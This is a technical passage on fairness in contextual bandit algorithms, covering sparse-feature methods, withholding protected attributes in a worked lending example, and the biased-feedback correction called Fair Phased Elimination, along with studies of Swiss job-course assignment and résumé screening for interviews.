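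The comparison with Lasso and MCP somewhat favoured OBSI, because half of the features were relevant and Lasso and MCP are designed for problems where only a few are. Swiers and colleagues also left out forced sampling, a standard part of many such algorithms that makes them try each arm a minimum number of times, citing the large batches and the measurement of fairness. However, *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) combines forced sampling with batches. When Swiers and colleagues raised the number of features, keeping half of them relevant, OBSI had the lowest regret up to about 40 features but not beyond that. They suggest that the algorithm may not become confident enough to admit useful features.

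### Sparse bandits

A larger literature on sparse bandits studies the same learning problem with the goal of increasing reward. The standard assumption is that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect the reward, with $s$ much smaller than $d$. Ariu, Abe and Proutière (2020), in *Thresholded Lasso Bandit*, cite advertising systems with $2^{24}$ features, or nearly 17 million. No algorithm could estimate that many coefficients accurately without an assumption of this kind.

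The most common tool is the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(r_t - x_t\cdot\theta)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|\theta_j|$$

When the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the Lasso moves every ordinary estimate towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an estimate of 0.15 becomes zero, which removes noise, but an estimate of 0.60 becomes 0.40, which understates a real effect. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) avoids this understatement because it stops increasing for coefficients larger than $a\lambda$, where $a$ is a second setting. With $a = 2$, the estimate of 0.15 still becomes zero, but the estimate of 0.60 is unchanged.

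Bastani and Bayati, in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, combine the Lasso with forced sampling. At scheduled times the algorithm chooses a particular arm regardless of the person's features. It uses these forced samples to discard arms that look clearly worse for the current person, then picks among the rest using estimates from all the data. Regret against the best arm for each context grows no faster than $s^2(\log d + \log T)^2$, so multiplying the number of features adds little regret. On records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely, the algorithm chose doses better than physicians' standard policy after 200 patients, but it increased the risk of a wrong dose for a small number of patients.

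Wang, Wei and Yao (2018), in *Minimax Concave Penalized Multi-Armed Bandit Model with High-Dimensional Convariates*, replace the Lasso with the minimax concave penalty (MCP) and reduce the regret bound to the order of $s^2(s + \log d)\log T$. They also come closer to guaranteeing that irrelevant features stay out. With high probability, their estimate matches the oracle estimate, which is computed with the relevant features known in advance, but only if there is enough data and the smallest nonzero true coefficient is well above the penalty level.

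In a forced-sampling round, a person's features cannot influence the choice, so the flip probability is zero. However, Bastani and Bayati fix the schedule in advance, so a person's place in the queue, which is itself an irrelevant feature, determines the arm. A lottery would avoid this. Under either method, exploration may harm someone today for the possible benefit of people in the future. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) notes that this can be repugnant, although too little exploration can also lead to unfairness.

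Later methods are better at removing irrelevant features. Ariu and colleagues found that the plain Lasso keeps too many of them, so their algorithm discards small Lasso coefficients in two passes and runs an ordinary regression on the remaining features. In simulations with 1,000 features, five of them relevant, it eliminated all the irrelevant ones faster than two other Lasso algorithms. The theoretical guarantee is only that, after enough rounds, the algorithm very probably keeps every relevant feature and at most a multiple of $\sqrt{s}$ irrelevant ones.

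Liu and Song (2025), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Algorithms for High-Dimensional Stochastic Linear Bandits*, prove that this kind of thresholding does better than the plain Lasso when an algorithm has to make estimates round after round. Their algorithm chooses at random for on the order of $s\log(dT)$ rounds, uses the Lasso until about round $s^5\log(dT)$, and then switches to the thresholded version. Its regret is within a factor of $\log s$ of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee. But the Lasso stage can be long. With ten relevant features out of twenty and 20,000 rounds, $s^5\log(dT)$ is about 1.3 million, so the thresholded stage would never begin unless the constant in front is very small.

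*Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chakraborty, Roy and Tewari, 2022) offers a Bayesian alternative that excludes features through the prior used in Thompson sampling. The prior first picks how many features matter, then which ones, and sets all other coefficients to exactly zero. It favours small sets, and the designer does not need to know $s$. If the posterior probability that registration day matters is 10 per cent, the feature enters about one draw in ten, whereas OBSI would include or exclude it for everyone until the next update.

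*Navigating Sparsities in High-Dimensional Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Chen and Zheng, 2025) proposes an algorithm called HOPE for problems with at least as many features as rounds. HOPE tries all the arms in turn, then uses the resulting data to select the relevant features and make every later choice. Because it stops learning after this initial exploration, any irrelevant feature it selects by mistake can keep influencing choices until the end.

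### Why low regret does not keep a feature out

Regret measures only lost reward, so an algorithm can have zero regret and still base choices on an irrelevant feature. For example, if two courses are equally good for someone, the service can choose between them based on registration day without adding any regret. Unlike a regret bound, meritocratic and similarity-based fairness rules constrain such choices directly.

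Near-ties have almost the same effect, and they are common enough to matter. Suppose that for small values of $\kappa$, the gap between a person's best two courses is less than $\kappa$ for about a fraction $\kappa$ of people. Suppose also that errors in the coefficients of irrelevant features can shift the estimated gap by up to $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, which is roughly how fast such errors shrink. The irrelevant features can then change the choice only for people with a gap below $1/\sqrt{t}$, and each change loses at most $1/\sqrt{t}$:

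$$\text{flip probability} \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad \text{expected loss} \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} = \frac{1}{t}$$

Over a million rounds, the losses add up to at most about 14, while the flip probabilities can add up to about 2,000. An algorithm can therefore have logarithmic regret while irrelevant features determine the course assigned to up to about 2,000 people. Most sparse-bandit bounds that are logarithmic in $T$ rely on a similar assumption about near-ties, called the margin condition.

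Some algorithms deliberately relax the exclusion over time. Bastani and Bayati reduce the Lasso penalty roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and explain that this lets in more features as data accumulate, until the model becomes an ordinary regression. Practically every feature then has a non-zero coefficient. This makes sense for maximizing reward, because with plenty of data the coefficients on irrelevant features are tiny, and the larger problem is that the Lasso underestimates real effects.

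The same limitation applies to recent work on learning which features are relevant. In *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, Flynn, Olkhovskaya and Rognon-Vael (2025) let the algorithm select from an infinite list of candidate features, including curves and other non-linear functions of the original data. When the candidates form a sequence whose later members have less and less influence, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{KsT}$. A variant of Thompson sampling comes within logarithmic factors of this bound if the designer knows an upper limit on $s$. An algorithm can therefore learn efficiently without a short list of features drawn up in advance, but the guarantee limits only the reward lost, not the number of choices that irrelevant features affect.

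### Verifying a feature before using it

A guarantee for every round requires a test whose errors are under control in all rounds at once. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sparsify Stochastic Linear Bandits*, use such a test for a different problem. In their model the *action* is a list of $d$ numbers, of which at most $H$ may be non-zero, and the algorithm has to find the best positions to use. There are no personal features to exclude. In the simplest case, the algorithm explores until the gap between the $H$th and $(H+1)$th largest estimated coefficients is more than twice an error bound $\varepsilon_c$, where $c$ counts the cycles of exploration:

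$$\varepsilon_c = \sqrt{\frac{h_1\ln(2dc^2/\delta)}{c}}$$

The constant $h_1$ depends on the noise and on the exploratory actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimates stay within this bound in every cycle. Estimation error can then account for a gap of at most $2\varepsilon_c$, so when the gap is larger, the algorithm has found the right positions and keeps them from then on. The method needs to know $H$ and requires a nonzero true gap, and it must explore for longer when that gap is smaller.

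The same reasoning would work for irrelevant features, even if the algorithm doesn't know how many there are. It could admit a feature only when one of the feature's estimated coefficients is larger than an error bound that holds in every round. An irrelevant feature's true coefficients are all zero, so its estimates exceed the bound only if the bound fails. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no irrelevant feature would ever affect a choice.

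Excluding irrelevant features this way means a long wait for the relevant ones. OBSI's experiment involves 20 features, five arms and 40 batches, or 4,000 comparisons. Keeping the chance of even one false admission below 5 per cent would require a cut-off of about 4.4 standard errors. If the arms were used equally, a typical relevant feature would take about nine batches, or 4,500 people, to pass. An exact guarantee would take somewhat longer, because the algorithm chooses which data it collects, so the usual normal approximation is not fully reliable. Until the first feature passed, the service would have to assign courses by lottery.

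Outside information could reduce the delay before an algorithm uses relevant features. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (2019) studies algorithms that receive both rewards and hints about which features are relevant. An employment service could ask its advisers which features they think matter and use those sooner, but any mistaken beliefs the advisers hold would then affect people until there was enough data to correct them.

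## Withholding a protected attribute that predicts the outcome

Withholding a protected attribute that predicts the outcome can permanently reduce reward. It can also change what the remaining features mean, because some of them partly indicate the withheld attribute.

A lending example shows both effects. Let $x = 1$ for an applicant with a clean repayment record and 0 otherwise, and let $s = 1$ for an unmarried applicant and 0 for a married one. The law bars the lender from using marital status. Refusal pays 0, and approval pays on average

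$$\mu(\text{approve} \mid x, s) = 0.3x - 0.2s - 0.15$$

In this invented example, half of the applicants are unmarried. Eighty per cent of the married applicants have a clean record, compared with 20 per cent of the unmarried applicants. The gap is deliberately large.

| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Average reward from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Married, clean record | 40% | 0.15 |
| Married, no clean record | 10% | −0.15 |
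| Unmarried, clean record | 10% | −0.05 |
| Unmarried, no clean record | 40% | −0.35 |

A lender allowed to use both features would approve only married applicants with clean records and earn 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060 per applicant.

### The proxy effect

Now take marital status away from the policy. Among applicants with clean records, 20 per cent are unmarried, and among the others 80 per cent are. Given only the record, the expected reward from approval is

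$$x = 1:\quad 0.3 - 0.2(0.2) - 0.15 = 0.11$$

$$x = 0:\quad 0 - 0.2(0.8) - 0.15 = -0.31$$

The difference is 0.42, but a clean record adds only 0.30 among applicants of the same marital status. The other 0.12 is the effect of being married, which the record's coefficient now includes. In general, dropping $s$ shifts the coefficient of $x$ by the effect of $s$ times the difference in average $s$ between people with $x = 1$ and people with $x = 0$. Here that is −0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.12. A record with no effect of its own would still get a coefficient of 0.12.

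Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, but 0.42 is the correct value for prediction. A lender that doesn't know an applicant's marital status predicts repayment best by treating a clean record as partial evidence of marriage, and collecting more data won't move the estimate away from 0.42.

The best policy without $s$ approves everyone with a clean record and earns 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 per applicant. The whole loss of 0.005 comes from unmarried applicants with clean records, who are a tenth of all applicants. They gain from the ban because the lender now approves them, at an average loss of 0.05 each. Approval rates are still 80 per cent for married applicants and 20 per cent for unmarried ones, because those are the shares with clean records.

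### What the benchmark does to regret

The permanent cost of fairness, compared with the best unrestricted policy, is 5,000 in lost earnings over a million applicants and 50,000 over ten million. Compared with the best policy that cannot see marital status, the lender loses only the earnings it gives up while learning. Suppose it runs the UCB algorithm described earlier, with separate averages for applicants with and without clean records, and the results of individual loans span a range no wider than 1. The algorithm then guarantees a loss of at most $8\log T/\Delta$ for each kind of record, where $\Delta$ is the gap between approving and refusing, 0.11 for clean records and 0.31 for the others. These limits add up to about 1,360 over a million applicants and 1,590 over ten million, so the learning cost per applicant shrinks towards zero.

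An algorithm can therefore comply fully with the law and still have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, if it is compared with a policy that breaks the law. *Partially Observable Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2024) includes a simulation of this effect, in which the algorithm received only a 10-dimensional observation of a 20-dimensional context. Thompson sampling had linear regret when it treated the observation as the whole context. A version that first reconstructed the hidden context did almost as well as one given that context directly.

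Reconstructing a missing feature is sensible when a sensor is broken. Reconstructing a protected attribute would defeat the purpose of withholding it, since the lender would be guessing marital status and then acting on the guess. A theoretical result in *Stochastic Linear Bandits with Partially Observed Actions* (Dasarathy, Gattani and Jain, 2026) shows that an algorithm that sees only a random part of each option's features cannot, in general, keep its regret from growing linearly. It can do so when the features have a low intrinsic dimension, because the visible features then help to fill in the others. The same redundancy lets a policy recover a withheld attribute.

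### When dropping a feature breaks a linear model

LinUCB's assumption of linear rewards still holds in the lending example after dropping $s$, because the expected reward given the record is exactly $0.42x - 0.31$. Marital status becomes part of the noise. *Thompson Sampling in Partially Observable Contextual Bandits* (2024) treats contexts that the algorithm observes imperfectly in the same way. It rewrites the reward in terms of the observation, with a noise term that includes the observation error.

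The assumption fails if the share of unmarried applicants is not a linear function of the visible features. Suppose repayment records come in three grades, 0, ½ and 1, and that 80 per cent of applicants in each of the lower two grades are unmarried, but only 20 per cent in the top grade. The average reward for approval is then −0.31, −0.16 and 0.11 respectively. Every straight line misses at least one of these values by 0.03 or more, even though the full model with $s$ is linear.

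Such a model is misspecified, and the error can last. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) analyses an algorithm for a fixed set of options whose expected rewards lie within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{dT} + \varepsilon T\sqrt{d}$$

The second term grows every round, by about 0.04 when $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and there are two coefficients. That is eight times the permanent loss in the lending example, but it is a worst case. In the three-grade example, the closest line still puts each grade on the correct side of zero, so a lender following it would make the right decisions.

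*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems, including LinUCB, has regret that grows linearly over time on some problems that depart from linearity. If there are only a few possible contexts, the lender can avoid this problem by keeping a separate average for each. With many features, the lender needs a more flexible model and more data to fit it.

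The mix of applicants can also change. If a marketing campaign raised the unmarried share of clean-record applicants from 20 to 80 per cent, the average reward from approving them would fall from 0.11 to −0.01. A model containing $s$ would still be correct, because the effects of the record and marital status would be unchanged. The model without $s$ would have to learn the new average from losses.

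### Old decisions by people who saw the attribute

Lenders usually have files on past loans, and the staff who made those loans may have had information that the new policy will lack. Suppose loan officers used to see marital status and approved only married applicants with clean records, because only they were profitable on average. The average reward for clean records in the files is then 0.15, while approving everyone with a clean record would earn 0.11. Marital status is a hidden confounder here because it affected both the old decisions and their results but does not appear in the data.

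A confounder can reverse a decision. If higher administrative costs lowered the constant in the reward formula to −0.28, approving everyone with a clean record would lose 0.02 per loan. The officers would still have made 0.02 per loan on the married applicants, so approval would look profitable from their files. A lender that started with 10,000 of these files would have to make about 10,000 more loans to people with clean records before its average over the old and new loans turned negative.

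That error corrects itself because the policy keeps approving people and collecting the results, but an error in the other direction may persist. If the officers had lent only to unmarried applicants with clean records, perhaps under a scheme for single borrowers, the files would show a loss of 0.05 per loan with the original constant. An algorithm that always followed its best estimate would then refuse everyone, so it would never collect the data needed to correct that estimate to the true average of 0.11.

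More records of the same kind don't help. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) notes that when the old decisions depended on a hidden variable, even a policy that uses only the recorded features cannot be evaluated without further assumptions. *Bandits with Mean Bounds* (2020) assumes, for example, that whoever made the old decisions saw the full context and always chose the best option. One can use such logs to bound the average reward, but not to determine it exactly.

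In the lending example, the officers approved 80 per cent of the applicants with clean records and earned 0.15 on each. If they always chose correctly, approving the other 20 per cent would have paid at most zero, so approving everyone would pay at most 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. If the lender also knows that no type of applicant loses more than 0.5 on average, approving everyone would pay at least 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The true value of 0.11 lies in between, and the lower limit is enough to justify approval. But the upper limit would be wrong if the officers turned away profitable applicants out of prejudice.

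Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, also treat confounded logs as partial information about the coefficients, and prove that a linear bandit can use this information to reduce regret. Treating the logs as ordinary data is riskier. In experiments in *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020), an algorithm that combined logs with new decisions had the lowest regret when the bias in the logs was small, but did worse than ordinary UCB without logs when the bias was larger.

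### Estimating with the attribute and deciding without it

The simplest procedure is strict unawareness, which means dropping marital status from both the records and the policy. But the lender then cannot detect or correct the confounding in its old files.

Alternatively, the lender can record marital status, estimate the full model, and hide the attribute from the policy. The old files then do less damage, provided that they include some loans to each kind of applicant. To score an applicant, the lender has to replace the unseen $s$ with an average, and the choice of average matters:

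$$\text{Average among people with the same record:}\quad 0.3x - 0.2\,P(s = 1 \mid x) - 0.15$$

$$\text{Average among all applicants:}\quad 0.3x - 0.2\,P(s = 1) - 0.15$$

Averaging among people with the same record gives the same scores as before, 0.11 and −0.31, and the proxy effect remains. These scores lead to the best policy in the class of policies that treat married and unmarried applicants with the same record alike. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) build legal limits into the policy class in this way. A policy must give the same answer whatever the value of $s$, but the estimates behind it still use $s$.

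Viviano and Bradic then add an ethical rule, which is to choose the least unfair policy among those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other permitted policy would benefit one group without harming the other. This is meant to avoid making everyone worse off to achieve equality. A legal restriction can weaken that protection. Suppose the rewards in the example were health benefits from a treatment, and unfairness meant the difference in average benefit between the groups. With $s$ available, treating only married people with $x = 1$ would be better for one group than treating nobody, and no worse for the other. If the law forbids that policy, treating everyone with $x = 1$, married or not, slightly harms the unmarried group. Treating nobody is then Pareto efficient and perfectly equal, so the method would select it.

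Averaging over all applicants gives scores of 0.05 and −0.25, a difference of 0.30, so the proxy effect is gone. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) designed this approach for variables such as postcodes and credit scores, which are useful but contentious because they correlate with race or age. The paper presents it as a way to keep more predictive accuracy than banning those variables would. In the example, banning repayment records would leave the lender with no way to tell applicants apart. The lender would lose 0.10 on the average applicant, so it would refuse everyone and earn nothing.

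With the original numbers, both averages lead to the same decisions, since a clean record scores above zero either way. They can diverge when scores lie closer to zero:

- With a constant of −0.22, clean-record applicants score 0.04 under the average that keeps the proxy effect and −0.02 under Pope and Sydnor's. The lender would earn 0.020 per applicant by approving them, but Pope and Sydnor's method refuses everybody.
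- With a constant of +0.13, applicants without a clean record score −0.03 and +0.03. Pope and Sydnor's method now approves everybody, and the lender earns 0.180 per applicant instead of 0.195.

Removing the proxy effect can thus reduce reward further than withholding the attribute already does, and it may help or hurt the group that the rule protects. The argument for removing it depends on which reasons count as legitimate. Someone who thinks a good record should count only for what it shows about repayment will object to the extra 0.12, even when it makes the prediction more accurate. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, expect the problem to grow as algorithms get better at finding proxies in large datasets. Their proposals include requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables. They also suggest requiring firms to collect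 and disclose data on protected characteristics, because estimating any such model requires those data.

### Removing information about the attribute

None of these procedures makes approvals independent of marital status. A lender that wants this can increase the disparity between groups by deleting the most obvious proxy, if several features jointly indicate marital status. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) gives an example with three features, two of which jointly indicate group membership. Deleting one of them and refitting the model raised the measured disparity between groups from 14.0 to 24.8 per cent.

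Altering a proxy may work better than deleting it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a test for lenders that estimates the probability of group membership from each feature and flags the feature if that probability passes a threshold. A second model then uses the applicant's other features to learn a correction for each flagged one. The lender needs the protected attribute to find the proxies and train the correction, but not to decide on a new application. Since lenders seldom observe race, they usually have to guess it, and errors in the guesses carry over into the test.

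Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, transform all the features together. One neural network turns them into new numbers, a second predicts the outcome from those numbers, and a third predicts the protected attribute from them. Training adjusts the first network to make the outcome easy to predict and the attribute hard to predict. The decisions of any policy based on the new numbers should then be independent of the attribute, even if the training data came from discriminatory decisions.

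This works only if the features contain useful information that is unrelated to the attribute. In the lending example they don't. Suppose the lender approves applicants with clean records with probability $p_1$ and others with probability $p_0$. Equal approval rates for the two groups require

$$0.8p_1 + 0.2p_0 = 0.2p_1 + 0.8p_0$$

which holds only if $p_1 = p_0$. The lender must ignore the record altogether, and its best policy is again to refuse everyone.

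Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, replace each feature with the person's rank within their own group. Someone in the top fifth of earners among foreign women counts the same as someone in the top fifth among Swiss men. With ties broken at random, the ranks have the same distribution in every group. In the lending example, the best rule based on ranks approves the top 20 per cent of each group, which means every unmarried applicant with a clean record and a randomly chosen quarter of the married applicants with clean records. The lender earns 0.010 per applicant.

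Ranking within groups requires knowing the attribute when each decision is made. Two applicants with the same clean record then have different chances because one is married, the kind of treatment that withholding the attribute was supposed to prevent. The table compares the procedures on the original example.

| Procedure | Uses $s$ in estimation | Uses $s$ in decisions | Approved: married / unmarried | Reward per applicant |
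|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes | 80% / 0% | 0.060 |
| Drop $s$ everywhere | No | No | 80% / 20% | 0.055 |
| Best policy in the class that ignores $s$ | Yes | No | 80% / 20% | 0.055 |
| Estimate with $s$, average over all applicants | Yes | No | 80% / 20% | 0.055 |
| Make the features independent of $s$ | Yes | No | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| Rank within groups | Yes | Yes | 20% / 20% | 0.010 |

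### Assigning job-seekers to courses in Switzerland

Removing this information may reduce the reward much less in practice. Bearth and colleagues tested their method on records of 64,262 people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The policies were small decision trees that used age, past earnings and whether people had a degree to assign them to programmes such as vocational or computer courses. The protected attributes were gender and nationality. The reward was the number of months in work over the following 31 months, which the researchers estimated for programmes that people had not attended. They measured the association between protected group and assigned programme with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

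| Policy | Expected months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree that does not see them | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Tree using ranks within groups | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |

Withholding gender and nationality removed less than half of the association, and ranking removed most of the rest. The loss was under a day of work per person, but the most profitable tree gained only about one day over sending everyone on a computer course, and withholding the two attributes gave up three quarters of that gain. The result shows that fairness sacrifices little where matching people to programmes hardly matters, but it is weak evidence about lending or hiring, where the decision-maker has to distinguish between applicants.

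When the researchers counted only employment in the second year, or only in the final twelve months, the tree given gender and nationality produced fairer assignments than the tree without them. In those cases, using proxies for gender and nationality created more inequality than using the attributes themselves.

### Hiring without race, ethnicity or gender

*Hiring as Exploration*, a résumé-screening study published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, also tested this kind of exclusion in a bandit. Li and colleagues had 88,666 applications to a firm that had interviewed about 5 per cent of the applicants. They trained their algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had the algorithms choose whom to interview from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The algorithms chose in rounds of 100 and selected as many applicants as the firm's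 recruiters had interviewed. The reward was 1 if an interviewed applicant joined the firm and 0 otherwise.

The supervised-learning algorithm relied on predictions alone, while the UCB algorithm added 1.96 times its bonus for uncertainty:

$$B(x) = \sqrt{(x - \bar{x})^\top V^{-1}(x - \bar{x})}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant and $V$ summarises how much each feature varies in the data collected so far. An applicant gets a large bonus for features that are far from the average, especially features that rarely vary. In the main version, the features included race, ethnicity and gender, so belonging to a small group could itself raise an applicant's score.

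Li and colleagues then removed the three attributes from both the prediction and the bonus. They kept other features that may correlate with those attributes, such as the region where an applicant studied.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 32% |
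| UCB | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 27% |
| UCB without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | 63.3% | 22.6% | Slightly below 27% |

For the 2,275 interviews in the test period, withholding the attributes would have reduced the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees from about 550 to 320, still well above the 210 the recruiters selected. Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews would have been close to their 13.3 per cent share of applicants.

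The largest change was the rise in Asian interviewees. Asian applicants made up 58 per cent of the pool, so when the algorithm had data on race, being Asian was a common trait that reduced their exploration bonuses. Without race, their less common educational and work histories had more influence on those bonuses. Asian applicants also gained from a change in the predictions. With race available, the model gave attending a highly ranked university the least weight for Asian applicants, but without it, the model had to use the same weight for everyone. Withholding an attribute from a bandit therefore changes both its predictions and its exploration, and the combined effect on each group is hard to foresee.

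The small fall in the hiring rate therefore reflects more than the loss of the attributes' predictive value. Withholding them made the predictions less accurate, but it also shifted exploration towards Asian applicants, who had relatively high hiring rates at this firm. The fall could be larger at a firm where the newly favoured group had lower hiring rates.

### The limits of evaluating a policy on old data

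The demographic shares are easy to calculate because the firm had that information on almost everyone, but Li and colleagues had to estimate the algorithms' hiring rates by weighting the results of real interviews. If applicants with a certain kind of résumé had a 5 per cent chance of an interview, each one the firm interviewed stands for 20 similar applicants.

Weighting gives the right answer only if the recruiters did not select on anything missing from the data, the same condition that fails when loan officers see marital status and the files omit it. The condition is fairly plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardised application, although they did see some details that the researchers left out, such as the name of a university. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a test. If recruiters could spot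 quality that the data did not record, the stricter ones should have chosen people who were more likely to be hired, and they did not. But the test covers recruiters' choices overall, so it could miss a recruiter who held one group to a higher standard and another to a lower one.

Li and colleagues made a comparison that needs no weighting, using only applicants whom the firm interviewed. They compared the half that the UCB algorithm ranked highest with the half that a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked highest. The firm hired 16.6 per cent of those whom only the algorithm ranked in the top half, against 6.3 per cent of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there. This version of the algorithm used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs.

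Old data also limit what a bandit can learn. If the algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates for interview but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. Its uncertainty about theatre graduates would shrink more slowly than in live use, so it would favour them for longer. The share of Black and Hispanic interviewees showed no clear decline over the 16 months, but a live algorithm would have collected more results on them and might have reduced their bonuses sooner. If the five theatre graduates were also better than the other 45 in ways the data did not record, the algorithm would overestimate the whole group.

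Whether an applicant is hired reflects the firm's judgement, which may be biased. Job-performance ratings were available for only 180 of the people hired, too few to train a separate model. An experiment could randomly assign applications to recruiters, supervised learning, and UCB with and without the protected attributes. This would remove the need for weighting and let each algorithm learn from everyone it chose.

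## Using the protected attribute to correct biased outcome records

The lending examples assumed accurate records, since a borrower either repays or does not. Many other rewards are human judgements, such as a supervisor's rating of a new employee. If supervisors give women lower ratings than men for the same work, an algorithm that learns from the ratings also learns the prejudice, even if the policy is not given the employee's sex.

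Suppose supervisors mark women down by 0.2, and career breaks have no effect on anyone's work. Half of the employees are women, and 40 per cent of the women have taken a break, compared with 10 per cent of the men. Women then make up 80 per cent of the employees who have taken a break and 40 per cent of the others. A model that leaves out sex gives a career break a coefficient of −0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = −0.08. The same proxy effect helped to predict real repayments in the lending example, but here it only helps to predict prejudiced supervisors' ratings. It also lowers the predicted ratings of men who took a break.

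A model that includes sex gives the career break a coefficient of zero and being a woman a coefficient of −0.2. The firm can then leave out the −0.2 when it scores applicants. Withholding sex from the model would be enough only if no other feature carried information about it. In that case, the prejudice would lower every applicant's score by the same 0.1, and the ranking would still be correct.

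### A bandit that receives biased scores

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study this problem when the arms themselves belong to two groups. Each arm has features $x$ and a known group $z$, which is either +1 or −1. When the algorithm chooses the arm, it receives the score

$$y = x\cdot\gamma + z\omega + \text{noise}$$

The arm's true value is $x\cdot\gamma$, which nobody observes. The bias $\omega$ raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other by the same amount. The noise has variance 1. Regret is the true value lost compared with always choosing the arm with the highest true value.

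The model corrects only the bias in the evaluation. Gaucher and colleagues consider it fair for a firm hiring piano movers to prefer stronger candidates, even if one group is stronger on average. The objection that women had fewer chances to gain the relevant experience would require a different remedy.

Suppose a firm hires repeatedly from two pools, A (women) and B (men). A typical hire is worth 0.7 from A and 0.6 from B, but with $\omega = 0.1$ their average ratings are 0.6 and 0.7. An uncorrected algorithm settles on B and then loses 0.1 on every hire, or about 1,000 over 10,000 hires. Judged by the ratings, switching to A would seem to lose 0.1 on every hire, when it actually gains 0.1.

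The firm can't find the bias from these two averages, because they could also come from fair supervisors and a better pool B. It needs another pool that connects the groups. Suppose a year of technical training is worth 0.7, a year of sales experience is worth 0.6, and the pools differ in training as follows.

| Pool | True value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A: women with a year of technical training | 0.7 | 0.6 |
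| B: men with a year of sales experience | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C: women with half a year of sales experience | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without bias, C's rating would be half of B's. Half of B's actual rating is 0.35, and C's actual rating is 0.15 lower. Of this shortfall, $\omega$ comes from the reduction in C's rating and $\omega/2$ from the inflation of B's, so $1.5\omega = 0.15$ and $\omega = 0.1$.

C has the lowest rating of the three and loses 0.4 per hire compared with A, so an ordinary bandit algorithm soon stops choosing it and can then no longer improve its estimate of the bias. Adding the group to the regression as one more feature doesn't help, because the algorithm then predicts ratings accurately, but its estimates of true value may still be far off.

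### Fair Phased Elimination

Gaucher and colleagues propose Fair Phased Elimination, which halves its permitted error $\varepsilon$ with each phase. Until the algorithm has determined which group contains the best arm, each phase has four steps.

1. **Compare arms within each group.** The bias is the same for every arm in a group, so it cancels out of these comparisons. The algorithm spreads its trials so that the largest estimation error is as small as possible, then drops any arm that scores more than $3\varepsilon$ below the best in its group.
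2. **Check whether to stop.** If $\varepsilon$ has fallen to about $(\kappa\log T/T)^{1/3}$, where $\kappa$ measures how costly the bias is to estimate, the algorithm stops studying the bias. It chooses the arm that looks best for the remaining rounds.
3. **Estimate the bias separately.** The algorithm works out which trials would pin down $\omega$ to within $\varepsilon$ at the lowest expected loss. These can include arms that it has already dropped as candidates.
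4. **Compare the groups.** It subtracts the estimated bias from the scores. If the best arm in one group now leads the best in the other by at least $4\varepsilon$, it discards the other group and continues as an ordinary elimination algorithm. Otherwise it updates its estimates of how much each arm loses and begins the next phase.

In the example, within-group comparison soon eliminates C in favour of A, but the algorithm returns to C to measure the bias. Suppose the average ratings of A and B are already known exactly. The standard error of the corrected gap between them is then $4/(3\sqrt{n})$ after $n$ hires from C. Reducing this to 0.05, half of the true gap, takes about 711 hires and loses about 284. Choosing B throughout would lose 1,000 over 10,000 hires but only 100 over 1,000 hires, so measuring the bias is worthwhile only in the longer case. The stopping rule is based on the same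 trade-off.

The published algorithm uses much wider safety margins than this calculation does. With its stated sample sizes, it would need more than a million hires to separate two pools that differ by 0.1. Its guarantees describe how losses grow over long runs, and a firm making a few thousand hires would need a less cautious version.

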